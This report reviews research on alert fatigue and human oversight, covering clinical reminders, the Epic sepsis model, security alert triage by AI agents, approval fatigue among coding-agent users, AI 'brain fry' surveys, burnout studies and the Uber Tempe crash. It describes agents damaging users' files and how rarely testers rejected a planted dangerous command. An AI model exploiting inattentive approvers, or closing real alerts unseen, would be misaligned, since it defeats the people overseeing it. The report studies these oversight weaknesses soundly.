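Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. For example, if clinicians who received three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, those who received four would accept 14%. If the extra reminders caused the difference, adding them could be self-defeating, because clinicians in this example would act on 0.56 reminders per visit instead of 0.60. But the researchers compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had more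 complicated patients, for whom a reminder was less often appropriate.

Other results fit the overload explanation less well. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. This is weak evidence against overload, because a full-time doctor sees more patients than a part-time one but isn't necessarily busier in any given hour. More surprisingly, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders.

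About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each additional five percentage points in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues count this as support for overload, reasoning that uninformative alerts take effort to sort. A simpler explanation is that clinicians had learned that repeats seldom contained anything new.

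The records of individual reminders support this explanation. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 88% of the repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. A doctor whose patient has refused a vaccine has a good reason to dismiss the next reminder, even on a day with little work. Some of the difference may also come from clinicians who habitually dismiss all reminders.

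In the test of desensitisation, acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably dropped because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. However, these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. Acceptance of the new reminders would then have had little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may still occur with some alerts.

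Workers also dismiss alerts that come at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, clinicians described quickly closing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. The reminders in Ancker's study also usually appeared when a chart was opened. One interviewee reported no fatigue from useless alerts because staff had stopped relying on them. A low response rate can therefore occur even when no one feels overwhelmed.

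None of these records show how often clinicians were wrong to override an alert. Many overrides are appropriate, and Ancker and colleagues could not review each decision because there were more than a million reminders.

### A sepsis model and the alerts it created

Machine learning has given hospital staff new alerts to investigate. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospital stays they studied.

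The model had an area under the curve of 0.63. Given one random patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, it would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MedCity News (2021) reported this as classifying 63% of patients correctly, which is a different measure.

The number of alerts was a more immediate problem for staff. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments, reports that the earlier results for admitted patients were a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. In every 1,000 hospital stays, that means about 23 patients flagged correctly, 170 flagged wrongly and 47 missed. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and they often already knew about that patient. Wong told MedCity News that the model offered "minimal benefit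 above usual clinical practice".

Epic had reported much better accuracy. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said the company's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. A meta-analysis covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, put the average at 0.65. The Michigan result was therefore close to average, but a hospital could not assume it would get the same.

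Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune with its own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits to four American health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same hospitals. When the researchers set the alert threshold to detect 60% of cases, the new version wrongly flagged between three and seven patients for each one it flagged correctly, compared with between six and 13 for the original.

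The table converts the published rates for the new version into patients per 1,000.

| Health system | Developed sepsis | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 109 |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 14 | 63 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 |

Even at MetroHealth, where the area under the curve was highest, four out of five flagged patients did not develop sepsis, because few patients there developed it. The figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model can't make reliable predictions for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and including them lowers the share of cases the model flagged in advance there from 60% to about 42%.

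A flagged patient can also set off many alerts because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as an alert, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours after an alert reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

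The new version is clearly better, but according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saved lives, so it is unclear whether its benefit justifies the checking it still requires.

### Security alerts

Analysts in security operations centres watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of the alerts and said that 83% were false. Vectra AI has an interest in showing that analysts need help, and the 83% is the teams' own figure, without an independent check.

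If the figures are roughly right, analysts can handle about 1,480 alerts a day, and about 760 of each day's alerts are real. They have time for all the real alerts but can't tell in advance which ones are real. If they picked alerts at random, they would reach only about 250 of the real ones.

Conklin and colleagues cite research in which analysts learned to ignore whole classes of alerts that could be explained by harmless activity on their own network. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it fails when a real attack triggers an alert that looks like the harmless ones. In their main example, set on a submarine, some alerts never clear because their cause is part of the system as installed. The technician who monitors these alerts also operates the combat system.

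Many centres are starting to use AI agents to investigate alerts before an analyst sees them. As an invented example, suppose an agent closes 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones. The analysts' daily list would drop from 4,484 alerts to about 1,100, which they could finish, and two-thirds of those would be real. But the agent would also close about 38 real alerts a day before anyone saw them. A centre would have to check a sample of the closed alerts to measure its own error rates.

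These agents also explain each decision step by step and, like coding agents, write faster than people can read. Conklin and colleagues propose passing fewer minor alerts to the operator when the submarine's data suggest that the crew is busy. They have not tested this with operators, and they warn that it could encourage people to approve the AI's decisions without thinking. They cite only one long-term study of analysts using language models in a working centre. Those analysts used the models to understand what was happening and made the final decision themselves.

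### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, change a file or connect to another system. Each request is an alert that stops the work until someone answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 97% of the agent's approval requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic suggests that such a high rate means many users are clicking by reflex.

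Like notes that doctors sign unedited, a high approval rate alone does not prove inattention. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A careful developer rejects those 10, along with 20 harmless but unnecessary ones. A careless developer rejects 30 harmless requests on a whim and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they are willing to disagree with it. But users have more reasons to reject a plan than to reject a single command. A developer might prefer another design, for example, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how carefully people read.

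Tests that plant a dangerous request provide better evidence, because the right answer is known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were probably recognisable as dangerous. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

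Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it could also partly reflect differences between people, since those who click quickly get through more requests. The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are, because they were not working on their own code and had little to lose, or more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, 13.6% is so low that manual approval would be a dependable safeguard only if these biases were very large.

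Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's data, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The published approval rate therefore covers only the requests that people still answer one by one.

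Developers say they save their attention for riskier requests. Of the 107 whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permissions, 77% said they checked more closely when a request involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges. More generally, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One developer said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. These are self-reports, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to notice a command that should have attracted this kind of scrutiny.

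*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. They may have been relying on the later code review to catch mistakes, but that review comes too late to undo some harms, such as a leaked password. Developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% versus 43%), perhaps because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and face more requests.

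Reading an approval request closely is sometimes not enough to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 105 of them the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not contain enough information to judge it (some reports fell into both groups). The reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because they include only cases that went wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a developer would have to open the file to know what they were approving.

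## Surveys and workplace observation of AI users

A coding agent's log can show that a developer approved 200 requests in a day, but not whether the developer went home exhausted. Researchers have to ask people or watch them work to find that out. In March 2026, researchers from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey in which they named this exhaustion "AI brain fry".

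### The "AI brain fry" survey

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. ITPro reports that the researchers set up the survey after seeing online complaints of burnout.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* quotes the main question, which asked AI users whether they had ever experienced "mental fatigue that results from excessive use of" AI tools, or from interacting with them or overseeing them, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Fourteen percent said yes. They described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. One finance director had gone back and forth with an AI tool for so long that they could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

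The researchers also compared workers by how much oversight their use of AI required. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *'AI brain fry' is real* that reading and interpreting chatbot-written text takes a lot of oversight, while leaving an agent to do administrative tasks takes less. The table gives the main comparisons, most of them from The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*.

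| Group | Measure | Compared with other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy oversight of AI | Mental effort | 14% higher |
| | Mental fatigue | 12% higher |
| | Information overload | 19% higher |
| Reported brain fry | Decision fatigue | 33% higher |
| | Major errors | 39% more |
| | Intend to quit | 34%, against 25% |
| Use AI to replace repetitive tasks | Burnout | 15% lower |

Workers who used two AI tools felt more productive than those who used one, and those who used three felt the most productive. Perceived productivity was lower among those who used four or more. The share who reported brain fry ranged from 6% in legal departments to 26% in marketing.

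The researchers reconcile the lower burnout in the last row with the rest of the table by treating burnout and brain fry as different conditions. Burnout is emotional exhaustion from long-lasting stress at work, while brain fry is mental fatigue from too much thinking. A worker who hands dull data entry to AI could therefore feel less burned out, while a colleague who spends the day checking AI-written reports could feel more mentally tired.

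### Weaknesses in the question and the comparisons

To answer the main question, people must make three judgements at once: that they were mentally tired, that AI caused it, and that the demands exceeded their capacity. People can usually tell that they are tired but are less reliable judges of the cause. Someone who used AI for six hours to meet a tight deadline might blame the AI, the deadline or a bad night's sleep. The researchers' label may also encourage people to blame AI, because it makes an ordinary bad afternoon sound like a recognised complaint.

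The 14% is also hard to interpret because it includes everyone who has "ever" felt this way, whether once or every day. It would help to know how many of the same people had ever felt mentally exhausted by email or meetings. If 40% had felt that way about email, 14% would look low.

The percentages for oversight don't depend on the label, but they do depend on how the answers are numbered. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, information overload averages 2.0 among workers who do little oversight and 2.38 among those who do a lot, a difference of 19%. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1.0 and 1.38, a difference of 38%. A percentage difference between ratings is therefore a poor measure of how much more tired people are, and the table doesn't show that oversight affects overload more than fatigue.

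The nine-point gap in intention to quit is easier to interpret, but it is imprecise because at most 208 people (14% of 1,488) reported brain fry. Roughly calculated, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16 points. The gap is a difference between two groups at one time, although The Decoder describes it as a rise.

The researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't show what caused what. Heavy oversight may tire people, but tired people may also find checking harder and so report more of it, or employers may give the most demanding work to the people who use AI most. Julie Bedard of BCG told Axios that the team had seen the problem among workers regarded as high performers, who may have had heavier workloads before they used AI. Mood could also produce some of these links, because someone having a bad month may answer every question more negatively.

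The peak at three tools is even weaker evidence. METR's trial showed that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed, so people may not get the most done with the number of tools that makes them feel most productive. The Decoder calls three tools "the limit", but the number of tools someone uses can also differ from the number of machines they supervise. A developer may run six agents in one tool, and a marketer may use four tools one after another. The figure is close to the two to four sessions that most of Microsoft's experienced developers ran, but this could easily be a coincidence.

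BCG's business is another reason for caution. The researchers conclude that employers can solve the exhaustion AI causes by redesigning jobs and managing AI better, and BCG sells help with both. However, BCG also sells advice on AI, so it has little to gain from saying that AI exhausts people, which counts in the survey's favour.

### Eight months in a technology company

The survey can't show how using AI might exhaust people. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied this by observing a US technology company with about 200 employees. Ye told Laura Counts of the university's business school that she regularly spent time at the company over eight months, sitting in on meetings and watching people move between tasks. She also carried out more than 40 interviews, asking people to go through their work step by step and say what had changed since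 they began using AI. She and Ranganathan began with no hypothesis about whether AI would increase or reduce work.

The researchers concluded that AI had intensified work in three ways. People took on a wider range of tasks, including some that a colleague would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They also worked during time that used to be a break, for example by sending a prompt at lunch, just before a meeting or in the evening. And they kept several pieces of work going at once. Willison (2026), a software developer who finds his own AI-assisted work exhausting, quotes the researchers' examples: people wrote code by hand while AI wrote an alternative version, ran several agents in parallel, and revived long-postponed tasks because AI could do them in the background.

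AI made it easy to start tasks, so people started more of them, often without their managers asking them to. Ye describes how this can turn into pressure. When people produce more, their colleagues and managers come to expect it, and people then use AI to do still more.

This kind of research is good at finding things that a questionnaire would miss. A survey might ask how many hours people work, but few would ask whether someone sends prompts while eating. Ye could also observe some of these habits directly instead of relying entirely on people's memories.

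But one company can't show how common the pattern is. Its employees had broad access to AI and worked in an industry enthusiastic about it. There was also no similar company without AI for comparison, so some of the extra work could have come from a new product or a competitor. Rogelberg writes that the heavier workload led to more burnout and made the company less efficient in the long run. Ye herself was more cautious, telling Counts that constant switching and less recovery can harm judgement and increase errors over time, and that people "sometimes" described feeling stretched.

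### Energising by the moment, draining overall

Ye was most surprised that people talked about AI differently depending on the period they had in mind. They spoke of momentum and of being able to do more when they described prompting and experimenting, but some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose an employee sends eight prompts a day during short breaks, each taking two minutes. Each prompt is satisfying because it quickly produces something useful. Together they take only 16 minutes, but the employee has also lost eight breaks and has eight results to read, judge and fit into other work. The employee doesn't notice the lost breaks while sending the prompts. The employee must also divide attention between the unfinished threads and everything else, and, as Altmann and Trafton's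 theory predicts, will need time to recall what each thread was for. Rogelberg quotes an extreme case, the software engineer Francesco Bonacci, whose use of AI left him with a large number of half-finished projects.

Losing easy tasks may have a similar effect to losing breaks. In *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the psychotherapist Amy Morin argues that undemanding tasks such as tidying an inbox give people a rest between harder ones. If so, a worker who spends an hour on difficult decisions because AI has taken over an hour of data entry would find the day more tiring, even though its length hasn't changed.

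The evidence that easy tasks are restful is indirect. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites research from the University of Texas at Austin in which short, low-effort pauses raised productivity, while longer interruptions such as lunch lowered it when people first returned to work. That research did not study easy tasks or measure tiredness. The claim also seems to conflict with BCG's finding that people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks were less burned out. Both could be true if routine work is restful in small amounts but demoralising in large ones.

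BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a larger survey, suggests that people may enjoy the strain at first. Among regular users who had started within the past six months, the share who enjoyed their work more was 43 percentage points higher when AI had increased their cognitive load. Among those who had used AI for more than a year, the gap was 21 points. The novelty of a mental challenge may wear off, but these are different people, and the early adopters may never have felt the same excitement. The 21-point gap also shows that increased mental strain is not always unwelcome, even after a year.

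### From doing the work to checking it

In that survey, BCG asked 11,749 office workers, managers and senior leaders in 14 markets how AI had changed their work. A market could be a single country or a group, such as the Nordic countries.

| Change in the person's work | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took over simpler tasks and left complex, high-stakes work | 67% | 17% | 16% |
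| More time goes on reviewing and correcting AI output | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| The role has shifted toward managing and directing AI | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| The person makes more decisions | 41% | 24% | 35% |

In its press release, BCG (2026) says that 47% spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. This goes further than the survey results. An accountant who went from spending no time directing AI to spending an hour a week on it could agree that the role had shifted, while still doing nearly all the work. The survey is reasonable evidence that many jobs now include more checking, but it doesn't show that checking has become the main part of half of them.

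Lee and colleagues reported a similar shift from doing work to checking it in their 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. As with AI scribes, work may feel easier partly because people check less.

In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), many of the software professionals who took part said that the difficulty of using AI came from the extra work of checking what it had produced and then finishing the job. They also had to keep up with changing tools, and some reported fatigue, anxiety or overload. Others reported no difficulty, and one said that AI had made their work much easier.

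*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) distinguishes two burdens that developers may experience as one. The first is making sure that the AI's code is good enough to use, as when a developer tests a finished program for security flaws. The second is the mental strain of sorting through the AI's suggestions and prompting it again until it produces something usable, as when a developer compares six versions of the same function. The paper calls this strain "cognitive overload", although it need not exceed anyone's capacity. The paper also cites a *Harvard Business Review* article on how AI intensifies work, which appears to be the Berkeley study. If so, the citation adds no separate evidence for that claim.

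Some developers object more to the kind of work AI leaves them than to the amount. In *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a study of AI and burnout among developers, one participant said that AI let them get through mountains of work, "but I am losing my passion for the work". The study treats burnout as an imbalance between a job's demands, such as workload and pressure, and its resources, such as autonomy and chances to learn. By this reasoning, AI could increase burnout without adding work if it took away the part a developer found rewarding.

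Nurses described a similar change that had little to do with chatbots. Nart and Aslan (2026), in *Technology use in pediatric cardiovascular surgery intensive care nursing*, interviewed 24 nurses who looked after children in intensive care following heart surgery. The nurses considered ventilators, drug pumps and monitors indispensable. One said that the technology "reduces physical workload but increases mental workload". Several said that they did less by hand but had to watch screens, manage alarms, enter data and anticipate errors.

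Other nurses in the study said the monitors made them feel more in control because they could follow several patients at once. Many also said their training was short and came mostly from the manufacturers, so some of the mental work may have come from not knowing the equipment well. The interviews lasted about half an hour, and the nurses recommended one another for the study, so participants may have had similar views. Their accounts help explain how monitoring technology changes the work, but they can't show how much the mental load rose.

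BCG's larger survey also found strain and satisfaction together. Of 9,923 regular AI users, 41% said AI had increased their cognitive load and 67% said they enjoyed their work more. Senior leaders were the most likely to report each change (48% and 77%), while employees without managerial duties were less likely to do so (37% and 57%).

The overall percentages give too much weight to leaders, who made up about a third of the sample. In a hypothetical company where 80% of regular users are ordinary employees, 15% are managers and 5% are leaders, about 38% of users would report a higher load and 59% more enjoyment, based on BCG's figures. Leaders may also be describing a different experience, since many chose the AI tools their employees have to use.

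### Burnout among people who use AI a lot

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists in 1,143 Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023. Nearly 90% of those invited took part. The researchers used an established burnout questionnaire and counted people as burned out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or on detachment from patients. They compared radiologists who used AI regularly or consistently to interpret images with those who used it rarely or never.

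The radiologists who used AI were more often burned out, but they also had busier jobs. The researchers therefore weighted the answers to make the two groups more similar.

| | Regular AI users | Other radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Burned out, before weighting | 42.9% | 37.3% |
| Burned out, after weighting | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| Median images per day, before weighting | 131 | 100 |
| Median images per day, after weighting | 120 | 112 |
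| Median hours per week, before weighting | 45 | 40 |
| Median hours per week, after weighting | 44 | 42 |

Weighting reduced the gap in burnout from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3, so differences in the people and jobs in each group accounted for more than half of the original gap. After weighting, the AI users still read slightly more images and worked slightly longer hours, which could explain part of what was left. After further statistical adjustments, Liu and colleagues put the odds of burnout 20% higher among AI users. A 20% increase in the odds is a smaller increase in the share of people with burnout. The share in the table is only 6% higher among AI users in relative terms (40.9% compared with 38.6%).

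Burnout was more common among radiologists who used AI more often. Liu and colleagues think this strengthens their case, but overloaded hospitals may both use AI more and burn out more of their staff. They acknowledge that burnout could lead radiologists to use AI, rather than the reverse. The link was stronger among radiologists who knew little about AI, had little confidence in it or didn't want to use it. Perhaps AI is more stressful for people who are forced to use it, or perhaps burned-out people think less of any new tool.

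In contrast, another Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found that radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burned out, Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout*. They consider the evidence inconclusive and suggest that length of use may explain some of the difference in findings. That is plausible, because someone who uses AI on every image may have started only recently. But a survey of current staff also leaves out radiologists who burned out and left, so long-term users could appear less burned out even if AI did not reduce burnout.

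Parikh and Lexa also describe checking that adds work without improving the diagnosis. Some hospitals keep a permanent record of everything the AI marks on an image. Radiologists there worry about being sued if they dismiss a mark that turns out to matter, so some now explain in their reports why they disagreed with the software.

A survey that follows the same people over time is a better test than a one-time comparison. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses answers that more than 30,000 US employees gave to Gallup between 2023 and early 2026. Burnout was 0.115 standard deviations higher among people who used AI at least a few times a week at workplaces with no clear AI strategy than among similar people who rarely or never used it. The difference is small. If burnout scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would score higher than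 one from the second about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The gap shrank to about 0.04 among employees who said their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI. Makridis's other results make it doubtful that the plan itself prevents burnout. When he compared the same people at different times, a clear plan had no detectable effect on the link between AI use and burnout. The original pattern may therefore have come largely from differences between the people who work at well-run and badly run companies. Employees were also more likely to report a clear plan if their managers gave them good feedback, so their answers about the plan may reflect good management in general.

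Among people who changed employers, frequent AI use without a clear plan was associated with burnout 0.272 standard deviations higher, and a clear plan offset most of the increase. This is the study's best evidence that the workplace matters, because it compares the same people at two workplaces. But people don't change jobs at random, and someone who moves to a more demanding role may also start using AI more.

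### Surveys that find no harm

In a worldwide survey by the payroll company ADP, 11% of daily AI users were overloaded with stress, compared with 23% of people who never used AI (Hayes and Northup, *AI powers into the workplace*). Daily users were also about twice as likely to be fully engaged in their work. "Overloaded" here means a high level of negative stress at work from any source, such as an abusive customer or too much information. Daily users and non-users also tend to have different jobs, so the difference doesn't establish that AI relieves stress.

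ADP's daily users were nevertheless four times as likely as non-users to say they were less productive than they could be. Hayes and Northup suggest that people may feel they have done less when AI does part of the work. Another possibility is that AI raises how much people think they could do. Someone who used to finish 10 tasks out of a possible 11 might now finish 14 out of a possible 20, getting more done but falling further short. This would fit the widening ambitions that Ye observed in the technology company.

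Surveys with nationally representative samples avoid overrepresenting enthusiasts and people with complaints. Finland's statistics office ran one in 2023, with 5,742 employees and a 71% response rate. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, found that people who used AI were more satisfied with their jobs than people at workplaces without it, but most of the difference disappeared once they accounted for occupation, education, health and other characteristics. The remaining difference was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.14.

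Only 585 respondents used AI themselves, so the survey could have missed a small effect, but the interval makes a large average fall in satisfaction unlikely. AI users were also somewhat more engaged in their work, on a scale that includes feeling "strong and vigorous", which is close to the opposite of feeling drained. The clearest increase was among the 99 people who considered AI essential to their jobs, a small group. Few people were supervising AI agents in 2023, so the results provide little evidence about the kind of oversight that BCG asked about three years later.

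Other European evidence is similarly weak or mixed. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* used data on more than 8,000 employees in the European Union and found a small negative association between AI at work and wellbeing. The data did not support the proposed explanation that AI harms people by making them feel threatened. The measure of AI also covered software that assigns tasks or tracks work, so some of these employees were being supervised by software rather than supervising it. A *Letter to the editor* (2026) on working conditions cites longitudinal German research that found no significant harm to wellbeing from exposure to AI, and some signs of better health.

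The most direct challenge to the Berkeley study is *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which reports on a representative survey of workers in South Korea. The workers reported how much time AI saved them and how much their output had changed. If they had used the saved time to do more of their work, those who saved the most should also have had the largest increases in output, but the correlation was practically zero (0.008). Workers spent the time mainly on leisure during working hours and on other tasks.

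The two studies may both be accurate for the people they covered. Employees of an ambitious technology company may start another project when AI finishes the first, while an average office worker may take a longer break without telling their manager. In BCG's larger survey, 66% of regular users without managerial duties said their employer gave them little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved, which would leave them free to do either. The Korean results also don't rule out that work became more intense for everyone, because the "other tasks" could include the difficult or tedious work that AI can't do.

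Official labour statistics can't settle the disagreement, because they record hours and output. An office where people finish early and rest can have the same output per hour as one where they spend the saved time correcting AI's mistakes. According to the Korean study, productivity statistics may understate AI's benefits because they leave out leisure at work. They would also miss an increase in mental strain.

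## Accident investigations

Accident investigators use logs, video and interviews to reconstruct a single failure in detail, sometimes second by second, whereas surveys and productivity statistics average over thousands of workers.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's sensor data, video of the operator and records of her phone use. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the operator's job. The car drove itself around a mapped 11.2-mile loop. She had to watch the road and the car's behaviour, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had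 to report unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard.

The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On this trip, the car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 miles per hour to travel a third of a mile. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, including seven times for at least three seconds.

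She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes, and the video showed her putting a phone in the console before she set off. Her account with a video service streamed a television show for the whole trip.

The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, shortly after the operator had looked down for the last time.

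| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies it as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies it as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
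| 1.2 | Classifies it as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it could not calculate that the object was moving across the road, so it treated the object as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

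Uber's engineers built in the one-second braking delay because they worried that false detections would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the alarm came too late for anyone to respond.

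About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Her quick response is little evidence of how she would handle a failure that triggered no alert.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react. The car had come out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. This estimate may be slightly generous, because Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and even an attentive one might have spent part of those 1.9 seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake. Still, someone watching the road would have had a good chance of at least reducing the impact speed, whereas the operator looked up with about one second left.

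The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her 73 earlier trips fit that explanation better than a vigilance decrement, since she may have learned over many shifts that the car seldom needed her. The show was also already streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during a dull drive. However, the NTSB had no measurements of her workload or boredom, and some people watch their phones while driving ordinary cars.

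### How Uber staffed and checked the job

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made recording simpler. The change also let the company put more cars on the road. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people in each car (Fortune, 2019).

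The NTSB criticised the change because it gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who could watch the road. The extra work does little to explain this crash, because she was not using the tablet. The loss of the second person is a stronger explanation, although the colleague with the laptop might not have seen the pedestrian in time either. A colleague would probably have helped most by discouraging the operator from streaming a television show, since few people would do that at work with someone sitting beside them.

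Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Nobody had reported this operator, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured how well she watched the road.

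Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and it assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. A British research centre's track test provided some independent support. In that test, the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

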